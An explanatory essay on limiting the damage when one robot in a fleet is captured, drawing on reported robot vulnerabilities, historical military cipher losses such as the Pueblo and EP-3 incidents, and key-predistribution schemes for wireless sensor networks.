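# Designing robot fleets so that one physically captured unit cannot compromise the rest

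## What a captured robot holds and how damage spreads

A robot fleet is a group of machines that one organisation runs through common software, common networks and usually a single control centre. Warehouses, farms, delivery firms and armies run fleets. In effect, so do the makers of household robots, since each vacuum cleaner connects to its maker's servers. Unlike computers in a data centre, fleet robots work in places their owner does not control, where somebody can pick one up. Capture means that an adversary gains physical possession of a unit, for minutes or for good, by stealing it, salvaging it after a crash or buying one. The engineering problem is to limit the loss to that one machine.

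Suppose a company runs 500 delivery robots in a city, and number 217 disappears from a pavement one night. The company can replace the hardware. The contents are harder to write off, because a typical unit carries most of the following. (A credential is any data a machine uses to prove who it is or what it may do, such as a key, certificate, token or password.)

| Inside robot 217 | Purpose | What a thief might do with it |
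|---|---|---|
| Identity key | Proves to servers that this is robot 217 | Pose as robot 217 |
| Group keys | Let the current members of a group exchange messages | Listen to the group or send it messages |
| Wi-Fi and cloud credentials | Connect the robot to the depot and the fleet servers | Reach other machines on those networks |
| Operator accounts | Let technicians log in for repairs | Log in to other robots, if the same password works there |
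| Software | Runs the machine | Search it for flaws that other units share |
| AI model | Recognises kerbs, doors and people | Copy it, or look for inputs that mislead it |
| Maps | Guide the robot | Learn the layout of buildings |
| Logs and mission data | Help with planning and repair | Learn routes, customers and coming tasks |

Some products store these things with very little protection. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* describes Shark vacuum cleaners that stored Wi-Fi passwords in plain text and kept maps of their owners' homes. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10274* (2020), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the MiR100, a mobile industrial robot. Its access tokens depended on default passwords that anyone could look up, and an attacker on the robot's network could copy every indoor map it had stored.

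Designers sometimes underrate the danger of an attacker reading a robot's files. *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019), a draft covering robots that run the open-source framework ROS 2, scores each threat by adding five marks of 1 to 3, one of them for damage. An attacker who alters a robot's files by physical access scores 15, the maximum. One who only reads them scores 13, because the draft gives reading the lowest mark for damage. That ranking seems fair for a single robot, but it is probably the wrong way round for a fleet of 500, because altered files spoil one robot, while a key copied from those files may give the attacker access to the other 499.

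### Keys, certificates and the chips that guard them

Symmetric cryptography uses the same key to scramble and unscramble a message, so the sender and receiver must both hold that key. It is fast and suits small processors, but giving every pair of robots its own key requires many keys. A fleet of 500 robots would need 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 keys, and each robot would have to store 499 of them. Using one key for the whole fleet is far simpler, which partly explains why manufacturers keep choosing it.

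Public-key cryptography gives each robot two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can share with anyone. To sign a message, the robot uses the private key to compute a short value that depends on the message. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it, but cannot use the public key to forge a signature. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given unit. Once the company has signed a certificate for each of the 500 robots, a server can recognise a robot it has never dealt with before, and robot 217 needs only one long-term secret, its own private key.

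A key in ordinary memory is easy to copy, so designers put valuable keys in special hardware. A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a chip that stores keys and releases them only if the unit's software is unaltered. It can also support attestation, signed evidence of what software the unit is running. A secure element is a small tamper-resistant chip that uses keys without revealing them. It receives data and returns a signature, while the key stays inside the chip. A hardware security module, or HSM, does the same for an organisation's most valuable keys and is usually kept at headquarters, away from the robots. A unit's root of trust is the hardware or code on which all its other checks depend.

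A thief who has the whole working robot can often still make its secure element sign data without learning the key. Zeroization, the deliberate erasure of keys on command or when a sensor detects tampering, prevents this if it happens in time. Revocation tells the rest of the system to stop accepting a credential. A company can also keep an allow-list of units that may connect and remove the captured robot from it. Both methods leave an exposure window, the time between the thief's first use of the credentials and the moment every other party refuses them. Least privilege, the rule that each unit gets only the permissions its task needs, limits what the thief can do during that window.

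### What the thief can do, and for how long

In *Survey on UAV Cellular Communications*, Fotouhi, Qiang and colleagues (2018) sort attackers who hold a captured drone into three levels of capability, a scheme they credit to a 2017 book by Kamesh Namuduri and colleagues. A low-capability attacker takes the drone apart and reads its data through ordinary connectors such as USB. A medium-capability attacker gets into the embedded computer through JTAG, an interface engineers use to test and debug circuits. A high-capability attacker attacks the chips themselves, for instance by measuring physical effects of their operation, such as power use, or by causing errors in them.

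The survey pairs each grade with a defence: self-destruction for the low grade, encryption of stored data for the medium, and stronger cryptography with secure key management for the high. Self-destruction is an odd answer to the weakest attacker, and Fotouhi and colleagues warn that it endangers the public. Zeroization gives most of the same benefit by destroying a few keys while leaving the robot intact. Fotouhi and colleagues also concede that encryption may only delay an attacker, but a two-week delay helps a lot if the owner revokes the robot's credentials on the second day.

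These grades measure skill but leave out time and the number of units, which also affect what an attacker can get from robot 217. Someone with five minutes beside a charging dock can reach only the labels, buttons and any connectors the designer left open. But if they leave the robot in service, the company notices no loss and revokes nothing. A thief with the robot on a workbench has weeks and can open the casing, but with only one unit, a mistake that triggers zeroization may end the attempt. A state laboratory with ten units can ruin nine while learning how to open the tenth, and can compare them to see which secrets are the same in all ten. A designer should assume that such a laboratory will eventually extract whatever robot 217 holds.

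Putting a secure element in every drone has been a known defense against the strongest attackers for some time. Akram, Markantonakis and colleagues (2017), in *Security, Privacy and Safety Evaluation of Dynamic and Static Fleets of Drones*, named capture and attacks on communications as the two main ways to attack a fleet, and pointed to earlier work that used this defense. Practice seems to have lagged behind the research. Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues (2026), in *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning*, wrote that commercial swarms rarely carry such hardware because of limits on battery and computing power.

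Workbench attacks are easier than the grading suggests, for two reasons. First, when a robot is on general sale, an attacker can get one for the retail price without alerting anyone. The researcher who found the Shark flaw, who goes by tokay0, worked only on vacuums he had bought. Second, the necessary skill is easier to come by. *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026), by a researcher at the security firm IOActive, describes tests in which an AI agent was given three consumer robots and no information beyond their product names. With human guidance, it found 38 vulnerabilities. The firm estimates that a consultant with such tools can do in hours what used to take weeks. All three robots lacked basic protections, so the tests do not show that AI makes it any easier to break into a good secure element.

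### Three routes out of the captured unit

Harm can spread from robot 217 to the rest of the fleet through a secret it shares with other units, a permission broader than it needs, or a flaw that all units have.

#### A shared secret

If all 500 robots in a fleet accept commands under one key, anyone who extracts that key from one robot can command the other 499. If each robot has a 1 per cent chance of being captured in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that none is captured that year is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent.

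Manufacturers have shipped robots that share a key. GCVE's *ECOVACS lawnmowers and vacuums static BLE GATT encryption key* reports that these products protected their Bluetooth messages with one static key, which let an attacker within radio range control any robot that used it. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found the same flaw in a humanoid robot. One layer of its encryption used a 128-bit key, which is too long to guess, but every unit carried the same one, so anyone who extracted it from one robot had it for all of them. The paper therefore puts the key's effective strength at zero bits.

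Revocation is nearly useless here because if the company's servers reject the shared key, they reject the other 499 robots along with the stolen one. The company has to load a new key into every remaining robot, and it cannot safely use the old key to protect the new one in transit.

The defence is to give each unit its own credential. A recent proposal by Yadav, Dixit and Kasbekar, *Quantum-Resilient, PUF-Based, and Anonymity-Preserving Authentication...* (2026), derives each drone's secret from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose tiny manufacturing variations give every chip its own value. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who holds the genuine drone can recover its secret in full. But that secret reveals nothing about any other drone's, and once the operator detects the loss, the ground station puts the drone on a revocation list and its peers reject it. The protocol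 is only on paper, and much of its protection depends on the operator detecting the loss.

Until then the thief can still pass as robot 217. Sabo and colleagues tested this kind of impersonation in federated learning, where each drone trains a common AI model on its own data and sends in only the resulting changes. They used small Raspberry Pi and Jetson computers in place of drones and gave the attacker a copy of one unit's credentials. When the genuine unit was offline, the training server accepted the impostor because the server required only the key as proof of identity. Such an impostor can feed false updates into a model that every drone will use. A key recovered from a crash site works without the aircraft.

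#### A permission wider than the unit needs

Even if each of the 500 robots has its own certificate, a thief can still control the whole fleet if the fleet server carries out any command from any holder of a valid one. Shark vacuums had this arrangement until July 2026. Each authenticated to Amazon's cloud with a certificate, but SharkNinja, the maker, had never restricted that certificate to the device carrying it. A certificate from one vacuum could therefore send commands to others in the same Amazon region, which could expose live camera pictures, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords. Over 24 hours in one region, tokay0 counted 1,517,605 serial numbers, and 673,816 of those devices answered a probe. These appeared to him to be reachable, but he took control only of his own machines.

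The attack cost the price of a couple of vacuum cleaners. A server rule tying each certificate to its own device would have contained the damage, and Tom's Hardware noted that this fix needs no new software on the robots. Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, reports that SharkNinja patched the flaw on 20 July, more than four months after tokay0 says he reported it. Rogerson quotes a penetration tester, Edwin Shuttleworth, who called it a "classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure". The Shark system properly checked who was making a request (authentication) but not what that party was allowed to do (authorisation).

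DJI made a similar mistake with its Romo robot vacuum. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the engineer Sammy Azdoufal set out to steer his new Romo with a game controller. According to IAPP's *Thought for the week*, the server treated his device's token as valid for roughly 7,000 others in more than 20 countries.

Least privilege limits the damage from this route. If robot 217's certificate allows it only to report its own position and collect its own tasks, a thief gains only those two abilities and loses them when the certificate is revoked. Until then, the thief can still make the robot report a false position, because permissions alone cannot ensure that its reports are true. Researchers call a group member that may send false or inconsistent information, by fault or by design, a Byzantine robot.

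#### A flaw common to all units

Good keys and narrow permissions do not protect against a bug in the software that all 500 robots run. The thief can study robot 217 to develop an attack that will work on every unit of its kind, which security engineers call a class break. The thief never has to switch robot 217 back on near the fleet, and revoking its credentials does not help because the attack does not depend on them.

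In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported two vulnerabilities in the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese maker Unitree. Each gave an attacker full control of the robot, one of them through an attack that starts over Bluetooth. Olivier Laflamme, who published the Bluetooth attack, thinks it can spread from one G1 to another, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2026) had warned in May of robots that infect their neighbours and form "physical botnets". Laflamme tested the spread on two robots in one room, so an infection running through a fleet of 500 is a plausible extrapolation from his test.

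The G1 case also shows how these routes can combine. A Unitree cloud service gave a robot's secret key to any customer with an account, without checking who owned the robot. That excessive permission helped make the shared flaw exploitable. Unitree added the ownership check in July and released new robot software on 1 September, which reportedly blocks the attack.

To protect against a flaw that all its robots share, the company needs fast fixes for every unit, signed updates so that nobody can substitute their own, and as few open radios and network links between robots as the work allows. Fast fixes are the least reliable of these defenses. A database that the Robotic Hacking Community launched on 2 December 2026 has 255 records specific to robots, and Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that only 127 of them had confirmed evidence of a fix.

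### Why steal a robot at all?

In Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot*, Juraj Janosik, vice-president of AI at the security company ESET, argues that attackers gain far more from compromising the fleet management console, the cloud services or the update channel than from compromising one robot, because they may then influence many devices at once. *How one breached AI robot can disrupt an entire fleet*, by Md Nur, quotes Janosik as saying, "Most organisations can absorb the loss of one device." The new database seems to support this view. Of 1,134 records the group assessed, covering robots, drones and their AI software, 897 describe flaws that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby, and only 8 describe flaws that require touching the hardware.

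Janosik is right that an attacker gains more from the servers than from one robot, but the argument treats them as alternative targets, and a captured robot often provides access to the servers. IOActive tested three products, including the Hookii Neomow, a robotic lawnmower with a built-in login that was identical across the fleet. Starting from one mower, the testers reached the maker's message server, which still had its default administrator password. There they counted 267 connected robots and confirmed that they could command any of them. Giving each mower its own login, with rights over that mower alone, and changing the server's password would have limited the damage to one machine.

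The count of 8 in 1,134 is weaker evidence than it looks because it records how an attacker uses a flaw, with little information about what the attacker needed beforehand. For example, the Shark attack runs entirely over the network, but the attacker first needs a certificate taken from somebody's vacuum cleaner.

The objection does hold for an attacker who tricks an administrator out of a password. That attacker doesn't need robot 217, so nothing in the robot's design will stop them. The company therefore has to protect its login service, fleet manager and update server separately, and make sure that no robot carries a credential that can control them. For example, the private key that signs updates belongs in an HSM at headquarters. Robot 217 needs only the public key, which would let a thief verify updates but not sign them.

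## Military ciphers built to survive capture, 1883 to 2001

Armies had to plan for captured equipment long before they had robots. During Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French general Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Lérida and Mequinenza. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist working in Paris, told this story in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), which set six requirements for any cipher an army meant to use for years.

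### What Kerckhoffs moved from the machine to the key

The second of the six requirements, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By "secrecy" Kerckhoffs meant that of the material part of the system, such as tables, codebooks and mechanical devices, not that of the key. His third requirement was that the correspondents be able to remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they liked.

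Kerckhoffs argued that if many officers carry a codebook that has to stay secret, the army risks losing it in every engagement that any of them fights. He thought this was reason enough to condemn the code dictionary that the French army was then using. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

If a cipher's security depends only on its key, an army can easily replace the secret. After a defeat, nobody can redesign and reissue every cipher machine in the field, but the survivors can agree on a new key. The principle doesn't limit how many people share that key, so a robot fleet that runs on one shared key can still satisfy it.

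The principle also doesn't help if nobody can change the key. A key that a manufacturer builds permanently into every lawnmower is effectively part of the machine. Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who cite the principle often forget the clause about replacing keys.

Kerckhoffs thought it essential that armies be able to change keys, but warned against counting on them to do so through the upheavals of a long campaign. Some of his contemporaries argued that a weak cipher would do, since wartime orders rarely need to stay secret for more than three or four hours. He answered that a message from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it matters for longer. He added that an enemy who has solved one message can at once read every other message in the same key. An enemy who captures the key can read them all without having to solve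 any.

### What a captor gains, and for how long

An encryption device has to store its key, so it cannot meet the demand that the key never be written down. Twentieth-century militaries therefore developed several practices to make a captured key less useful.

**Keys that expire.** The US National Security Agency (NSA), which designs American military ciphers, assumes when it issues a device that an enemy will eventually get one. Users normally change the key once a day, according to a 2001 review by the U.S. Navy and NSA. A captor with the device and today's key can read all of today's messages, including those recorded before the capture, and may be able to send false ones. Tomorrow's messages are safe if the captured unit did not also hold tomorrow's key.

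Units often hold more than one day's keys. After North Korea seized the American intelligence ship USS Pueblo in January 1968, NSA's *Cryptologic Cryptographic Damage Assessment* sorted the lost keys into expired ones, those for the current month and a reserve for later. Headquarters can protect future messages by cancelling the reserve keys in time, but it cannot stop an enemy that has recorded old messages from reading them with the expired keys.

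The NSA should have worried much sooner about the expired keys on the Pueblo. *Cryptographic Damage Assessment*, another document on the loss, records that the ship still had keys for November and December 1967. Officials learned this only when they debriefed the crew around the end of 1968. When the ship was lost, nobody at national level had reviewed the messages from those two months, so for most of a year the US had not worked out what the keys might have exposed.

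How much this matters depends on how long the message must stay secret. In *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, a set of lectures for new NSA staff, Boak (1973) says a code on a slip of paper is good enough for an artillery spotter calling for fire, because the message is worthless once the shell lands. He wanted other messages to resist attack for centuries. Daily keys alone cannot protect those messages if the unit keeps its used keys.

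If each network has its own key, a captor can read traffic only on the networks the captured unit belonged to, and only until those networks change keys. But two units on different networks cannot talk securely unless one of them holds both keys, so the units that coordinate with everybody carry the most keys and are the worst to lose. A fleet manager's vehicle that could talk to every group of robots in a city would have the same problem.

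**Encrypted stored keys.** A device can encrypt its stored keys with a second key kept elsewhere, such as on a small token that the operator removes. The NSA calls such a token a crypto-ignition key, and Boak's second volume of lectures, from 1981, has a chapter on it. Someone who captures only the device can't use the stored keys unless they also obtain the token or break the cipher. If they capture the token too, they have a working device with all its keys.

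A pilot can pull out the token that unlocks the cipher keys and throw it into the sea, but an uncrewed robot has nobody aboard to do this. If the robot has to restart by itself after a flat battery, it must carry whatever unlocks its keys, so a captor gets both. Later designers tried to solve this problem with automatic zeroization, which erases the keys without an operator.

If a crew erases every key before capture, the captor gets the hardware but cannot use it to read messages. The crew can erase keys in electronic memory quickly, but they have to shred or burn paper keys or sink them in deep water. Emergency destruction works only if someone notices the danger, knows what to destroy and has the tools. It also leaves the crew without secure radio.

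**Rekeying by radio.** Headquarters can send replacement keys over the air instead of flying them out on paper. The old shared key cannot protect them, so the safe method is to encrypt the new key separately for each remaining unit, under a key known only to that unit and headquarters. For robot 217's fleet that means 499 messages, though later group-rekeying schemes need fewer. The exposure window stays open until every remaining unit has received the new key, including any robot switched off in a shed.

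### The EP-3 on Hainan

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea with a US Navy EP-3E, an aircraft built to intercept radio and radar signals. The EP-3E's pilot regained control after a long fall and landed at Lingshui airfield on the Chinese island of Hainan, 29 minutes after the collision. The 24 crew members left the aircraft about 26 minutes later, and China held them for 11 days.

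A team from the Navy, the NSA and other services questioned the crew, examined the recovered aircraft and used a laboratory to re-enact the attempts at destruction. The review took about three months. Journalists had only a redacted military report until April 2017, when The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) disclosed the full review, which came from files leaked by the NSA whistleblower Edward Snowden.

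The aircraft carried devices for encrypting voice and data, small "fill devices" for loading keys into them, keys on punched paper tape, codebooks and a GPS unit. It also carried nearly a month's worth of keys and codebook pages not needed until well after the flight. The crew threw an estimated 95 per cent of the keys and codebooks into the sea. The table shows what happened to the main items, based on a reconstruction by the U.S. Navy and NSA.

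| Item | What the crew did | What China could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Most keys and codebooks, three of four fill devices | Threw them out over the sea | Almost certainly nothing, since finding them on the seabed was very unlikely |
| 16 keys and codebooks | Tore them by hand and scattered the pieces | Pacific messages from 31 March and 1 April |
| 16 encryption devices | Erased the keys and left the hardware intact | A look at American design methods |
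| Worldwide GPS key | Left it on the aircraft | A chance to mislead GPS users until a new key replaced it |
| Six portable intelligence computers | Threw out two and left four | Software and data on the computers left behind |

The reviewers rated the damage to American ciphers as low, meaning that the US could recover with normal effort. The NSA was partly judging its own designs, and the reviewers admitted that it might take years to see how China used what it had learned. But they assumed the worst case throughout, and their explanation fits the facts they report. The erased devices held no keys. The US had also lost devices of the same types before, and parts of one model had turned up on internet auction sites. At worst, China could learn how the NSA generated random keys and made its devices fail safely, and might copy those methods to protect its own messages.

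#### How many others held the keys, and how fast they changed them

The torn paper was more dangerous. American experts showed that they could piece together key tape torn in the same way, and some of the pieces never came back with the aircraft. To read anything, Chinese analysts would also have needed recordings of the encrypted messages. The keys belonged to particular networks in the Pacific. Most were designed to cover only 31 March and 1 April, which limited the loss, although one operations code ran for all of April. The NSA asked the people in charge of those networks what they had sent over the two days. Luckily, it was a quiet weekend, and they said they had sent little beyond low-level tactical reports that would soon be out of date.

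NSA staff began replacing keys on the day of the landing. They contacted colleagues in Okinawa to find out what had been on board, told the controlling authorities to cancel the compromised keys, and made sure replacements were in the region or on their way. They sent the new keys by radio where they could. Within 15 hours they had replaced every affected key except the GPS key.

About 250,000 users worldwide, including some in allied countries, relied on that key to check that GPS data was genuine, so a captor could have tried to feed their receivers false positions. US Space Command took 11 days to replace it, nearly 18 times as long as the other keys took. Nobody noticed any interference in that time, but one damaged aircraft had put all of those users at risk by carrying the key into China.

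Replacing the GPS key worldwide, which nobody had done before, would probably have taken longer if Space Command had not learned from operations in Europe to give users the next edition in advance. This practice conflicts with the reviewers' complaint that the EP-3 carried too many future keys. Reserve keys speed up recovery from someone else's loss, but they also add to what a captor finds in your own aircraft. Encrypting the reserve keys and releasing the unlocking key only to units still in friendly hands would ease this conflict.

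The EP-3 also had a crew to report its capture, an advantage that a stolen delivery robot lacks. Seven minutes after landing at Lingshui, the crew reported by secure radio that they were on the ground, so headquarters knew at once that it had lost the aircraft. But headquarters didn't know exactly what the aircraft had been carrying, because the inventory left in Okinawa was incomplete. Investigators learned of some classified material only when they recovered the plane.

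#### Destruction without practice

The squadron had a written emergency destruction plan with a checklist for individual crew members. A copy was on board, but nobody consulted it. Only one of the 24 crew members had taken part in a destruction drill in flight. Fifteen had learned something about the procedure but had not practised it, and eight had no training in it. There was no shredder, and the only tool was a dull fire axe about 16 inches long.

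Someone took a metal box of keys from the navigator and battered equipment with it until the box burst open and scattered the keys. The officer responsible for the communications-intelligence material believed the aircraft was about to come down in the sea, so he stowed the material instead of throwing it out. Wind noise and helmets made orders hard to hear, and many of the crew learned they were landing only when they saw land or heard the wheels come down.

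One crew member told The Intercept that they had about 20 minutes for all this and were "totally underprepared". The reviewers concluded that the crew had enough time to jettison everything sensitive, and that poor training was the main cause of the losses. Both accounts can be true, because people inventing a procedure in a damaged aircraft need much more time than a drilled crew.

The squadron owned an electronic key loader that could hold many keys and erase them quickly, but the crew hadn't brought it. If they had loaded the keys into it and left the paper tape in Okinawa, they wouldn't have needed to tear up any tape.

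Destroying things too early can also do harm. During the descent the crew cut power to a satellite radio, which wiped its stored frequencies, and destroyed the documents listing them. They could report their landing only because one officer remembered the right frequency and nobody had yet erased the key in that radio's encryption device, which they did after the last message. The reviewers recommended telling crews which equipment to leave working until they no longer need it. Similarly, a robot that erases all its keys at the first bump may be unable to tell its owner where it is.

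#### Secrets that nobody can replace

The intelligence computers fared much worse than the ciphers. The reviewers rated the damage to tactical intelligence-gathering against China as medium, meaning significant but recoverable with a concerted effort. They believed that Chinese technicians had copied hard drives from the computers left on board and then shattered them. The comparison is imperfect because the crew threw out most of the keys but only two of the six computers. Even so, the U.S. Navy and NSA saw a difference in planning behind the result. The cipher designers expected to lose their equipment, while the suppliers of the intelligence tools relied on crews to protect or destroy them every time.

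Headquarters can issue new keys so that captured ones are useless for future messages, but it cannot take back copied software. Nor can it take back most of what robot 217 carries besides its keys, including its maps, logs and AI model. For such material, the reviewers recommended encryption and, more simply, carrying less of it. The EP-3 had flown along the Chinese coast with notes on India and the Persian Gulf, and with program source code that nobody on board needed.

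## Sensor networks and captured nodes, 2002 to 2010

The EP-3's crew could throw keys into the sea and report the aircraft's landing. At about the same time, engineers were planning networks of unattended machines. A wireless sensor network consists of hundreds or thousands of small battery-powered devices, or nodes, which take measurements and relay them from node to node by radio. Proposed uses ranged from tracking wildfires to military surveillance. An aircraft might scatter the nodes over a valley that their owner did not plan to visit.

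Anyone walking through an area where a sensor network was deployed could pick up a node. Chan, Perrig and Song (2003), in *Random Key Predistribution Schemes for Sensor Networks*, pointed out that nodes deployed in large numbers have to be cheap, which makes tamper-resistant hardware hard to afford. Their example of a node, the Berkeley Mica mote, had a 4 MHz processor and 4 kilobytes of working memory. A public-key operation on hardware like this could take from tens of seconds to minutes.

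Public-key cryptography also drained the battery. *A Key-Management Scheme for Distributed Sensor Networks* (Eschenauer and Gligor, 2002) cites measurements showing that a mid-range processor used about 840 millijoules to sign a 1,024-bit block with RSA, a standard public-key method. Encrypting the same block with AES, a symmetric cipher, took 0.104 millijoules, roughly 1/8,000 as much. So designers turned to symmetric keys, which the owner had to load before deployment without knowing which nodes would land near each other.

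### One key or fifty million

A single key for the whole network would fit easily in a sensor node's memory, but capturing one node would expose every link, as it would in a robot fleet.

Giving each pair of nodes its own key limits the loss to the captured node's own links, but a network of n nodes then needs n(n-1)/2 keys, or 49,995,000 for 10,000 nodes. Each node has to store 9,999 of them, which takes about 80 kilobytes even with short 64-bit keys, 20 times the working memory of a Mica mote. Most of those keys would go unused, since a node might have only 40 others within radio range. Adding a node later would mean sending a new key to every existing one.

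### Keys drawn at random from a pool

Eschenauer and Gligor proposed a compromise in which the owner generates a pool of P random keys, numbers them, and loads each node with a "ring" of k keys drawn at random from the pool. After deployment, each node broadcasts the numbers of its keys, but not the keys themselves. Two neighbours that share a key use it to protect their link. If they share none, they look for a chain of nodes between them in which each node shares a key with the next, and send a new key along it.

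The chance that two rings have at least one key in common is

1 - ((P-k)!)² / ((P-2k)! P!).

For P = 10,000 and k = 83, this comes to about one half. (Eschenauer and Gligor give 75 keys for an even chance, but their formula gives about 43 per cent for 75.) Such small rings are enough because a key from one ring can be paired with a key from the other in 83 × 83 = 6,889 ways, and each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching.

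According to random graph theory, a network of 10,000 nodes will almost certainly be connected if each node has secure links to about 20 others. A node with 40 neighbours therefore needs to share keys with only half of them.

Suppose an attacker captures one node and reads its ring. They now hold 83 of the 10,000 keys, so they can read any given link elsewhere in the network with probability k/P, or 0.83 per cent. A given key escapes x captures with probability (1-k/P)^x, so the expected share of exposed links between uncaptured nodes is

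1 - (1-k/P)^x.

Ten captures expose about 8 per cent of those links, and fifty expose about 34 per cent.

The number of nodes does not appear in this formula, so in a larger network an attacker can read the same share of the remaining links by capturing a smaller share of the nodes. Capturing 50 nodes exposes a third of the remaining links whether those 50 are a tenth of a 500-node network or half a per cent of a 10,000-node one. Chan and colleagues proposed limiting network size so that, until the attacker can read a chosen share of all links, a captured node reveals no more about other nodes' links than about its own. With rings of 200 keys, a one-in-three chance of sharing and a threshold of 10 per cent of links, they put the largest safe network at 1,159 nodes.

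With more memory, each node can hold a larger key ring, which reduces the damage from a capture. If the owner keeps the chance that two nodes share a key at one half, doubling the ring allows a pool four times as large, so each capture exposes half as large a fraction of the pool.

Revocation does little harm at first. A controller broadcasts the numbers of the 83 keys on the captured ring, and every node deletes any that it holds. Each uncaptured node loses less than one key on average. But after fifty revocations about a third of the pool has gone, and the chance that two nodes share a key has fallen from 50 to about 37 per cent.

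### Requiring several keys in common

Chan and colleagues changed one rule so that two neighbours may form a link only if they share at least q keys. The neighbours compute the link's key from all the keys they share, so an attacker needs every one of those keys to read the link.

However, two rings are less likely to share two keys than one, so the owner has to shrink the pool to keep the network connected with the same ring size. In the example above, with q = 2, the pool has to fall from 10,000 keys to about 4,100, so each captured ring reveals 2 per cent of the pool instead of 0.83 per cent. While the attacker holds a small part of the pool, the need for two keys outweighs this effect, and ten captures expose only about 2 per cent of links. Beyond about 56 captures, the attacker exposes more links than under the original scheme.

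With 200 keys per node and a one-in-three chance that two nodes share enough keys to form a link, Chan and colleagues report that fifty captures expose 4.74 per cent of links with q = 2, against 9.52 per cent in the original scheme. They defend the trade-off by arguing that small attacks need few resources and are easy to miss, since one silent node looks like radio interference, while the loss of many nodes is hard to explain away. That is reasonable if somebody is watching the network, but in a valley that the owner checks twice a year, an attacker could collect a hundred nodes with as little chance of being noticed as if they took ten.

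The same paper also proposes a stricter scheme, in which the owner gives each key to exactly two nodes and records on each which node holds the other copy. Captured nodes then expose nothing about links between other nodes. A node can also identify the node at the other end of a link, which it cannot do with a ring key, since several nodes may hold the same one. But if each node can store only 200 keys and any two nodes must have a one-in-three chance of sharing one, the network can have only about 600 nodes.

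### Blom's threshold

In the early 1980s, the Swedish cryptographer Rolf Blom had published a scheme that protects keys only up to a set number of colluding users. Stinson (1995) explains in *Cryptography* that the owner picks this number, t, and gives each user t + 1 secret numbers instead of a separate key for every other user. Any two users can compute a common key, and a group of up to t users who pool their secrets learns nothing about a key between two others.

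In a toy version with t = 1, all arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The owner chooses a secret formula that gives the same result when x and y are swapped, such as 20 + 7(x + y) + 3xy. Node 2 receives the formula with x = 2 filled in, which is 34 + 13y, and node 5 receives 55 + 22y. To talk to node 5, node 2 sets y = 5 and gets 99. Node 5 sets y = 2 and also gets 99, so both have the key without sending anything secret.

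An attacker who captures node 2 learns the numbers 34 and 13, which are too few to solve for the three secret coefficients in the owner's formula. The key between nodes 5 and 9 could still be any of the 101 possible values. If the attacker also captures node 5, they can solve for all three coefficients and compute every key in the network. Real systems use far larger numbers and a higher t.

For each scheme, the table shows the share of links between uncaptured nodes that an attacker can read in a network of 10,000 nodes, calculated with the formulas above. In both ring schemes, half of all pairs of nodes can form a link directly.

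| Scheme | Secrets stored per node | 1 capture | 10 captures | 50 captures | 83 captures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key for all | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Separate key for each pair | 9,999 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random rings, one common key | 83 | 0.8% | 8% | 34% | 50% |
| Random rings, two common keys | 83 | 0.02% | 2% | 32% | 58% |
| Blom, t = 82 | 83 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

For the same memory, Blom's scheme is clearly better up to 82 captures, although it needs more computation for each link. The choice to use it depends on how confident the owner is about the number of units that will be captured. That confidence is hard to justify for a product on general sale, because an attacker can buy t + 1 units.

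### LEAP and the first few seconds

In *LEAP* (Zhu, Setia and Jajodia, 2003), the owner loads every node with the same secret start-up key, which each node keeps for only a few seconds after deployment. Each node computes a personal key from the start-up key and its own identity number.

On landing, a new node broadcasts a greeting. Each neighbour replies with its identity number and a short code computed with its personal key. Because the new node still has the start-up key, it can work out each neighbour's personal key, check the reply and derive a separate key for the link between them. When a timer runs out, the new node erases the start-up key and all its neighbours' personal keys.

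An attacker who captures the node after that gains access to that node's links but learns nothing about links between other nodes, however many nodes they capture. When the owner detects a capture, the neighbours delete the keys they shared with that node. Memory use is modest, since a node with 20 neighbours stores about 82 keys, including those it uses to authenticate messages and broadcast to its neighbours.

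LEAP also has a group key for broadcasts from the base station, the computer that runs the network. Nodes can regularly replace this key with a new one computed from it by a one-way function, and erase the old one. A captured node then holds no expired group keys of the kind that caused the NSA trouble after the loss of the Pueblo. The captor can still compute later keys from the current one, so after a capture the base station has to issue an unrelated key. Nodes pass this key from neighbour to neighbour, which is far less work for the base station than sending a separate message to every node. In a network of 1,000 nodes with 20 neighbours each, the average node sends and receives about 1.4 keys per revocation.

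#### Does capture take longer than set-up?

All this depends on nodes erasing the start-up key before an attacker can read it. Zhu and colleagues expected set-up to take several seconds and thought that any node fit for hostile ground should resist an attack for that long, but they had no measurements of how long an attack takes. Three years later, Becher, Benenson and Dornseif wrote in *Tampering with Motes* (2006) that the effort needed to capture a node was still unknown, although most security protocols for sensor networks assumed that an attacker could do it.

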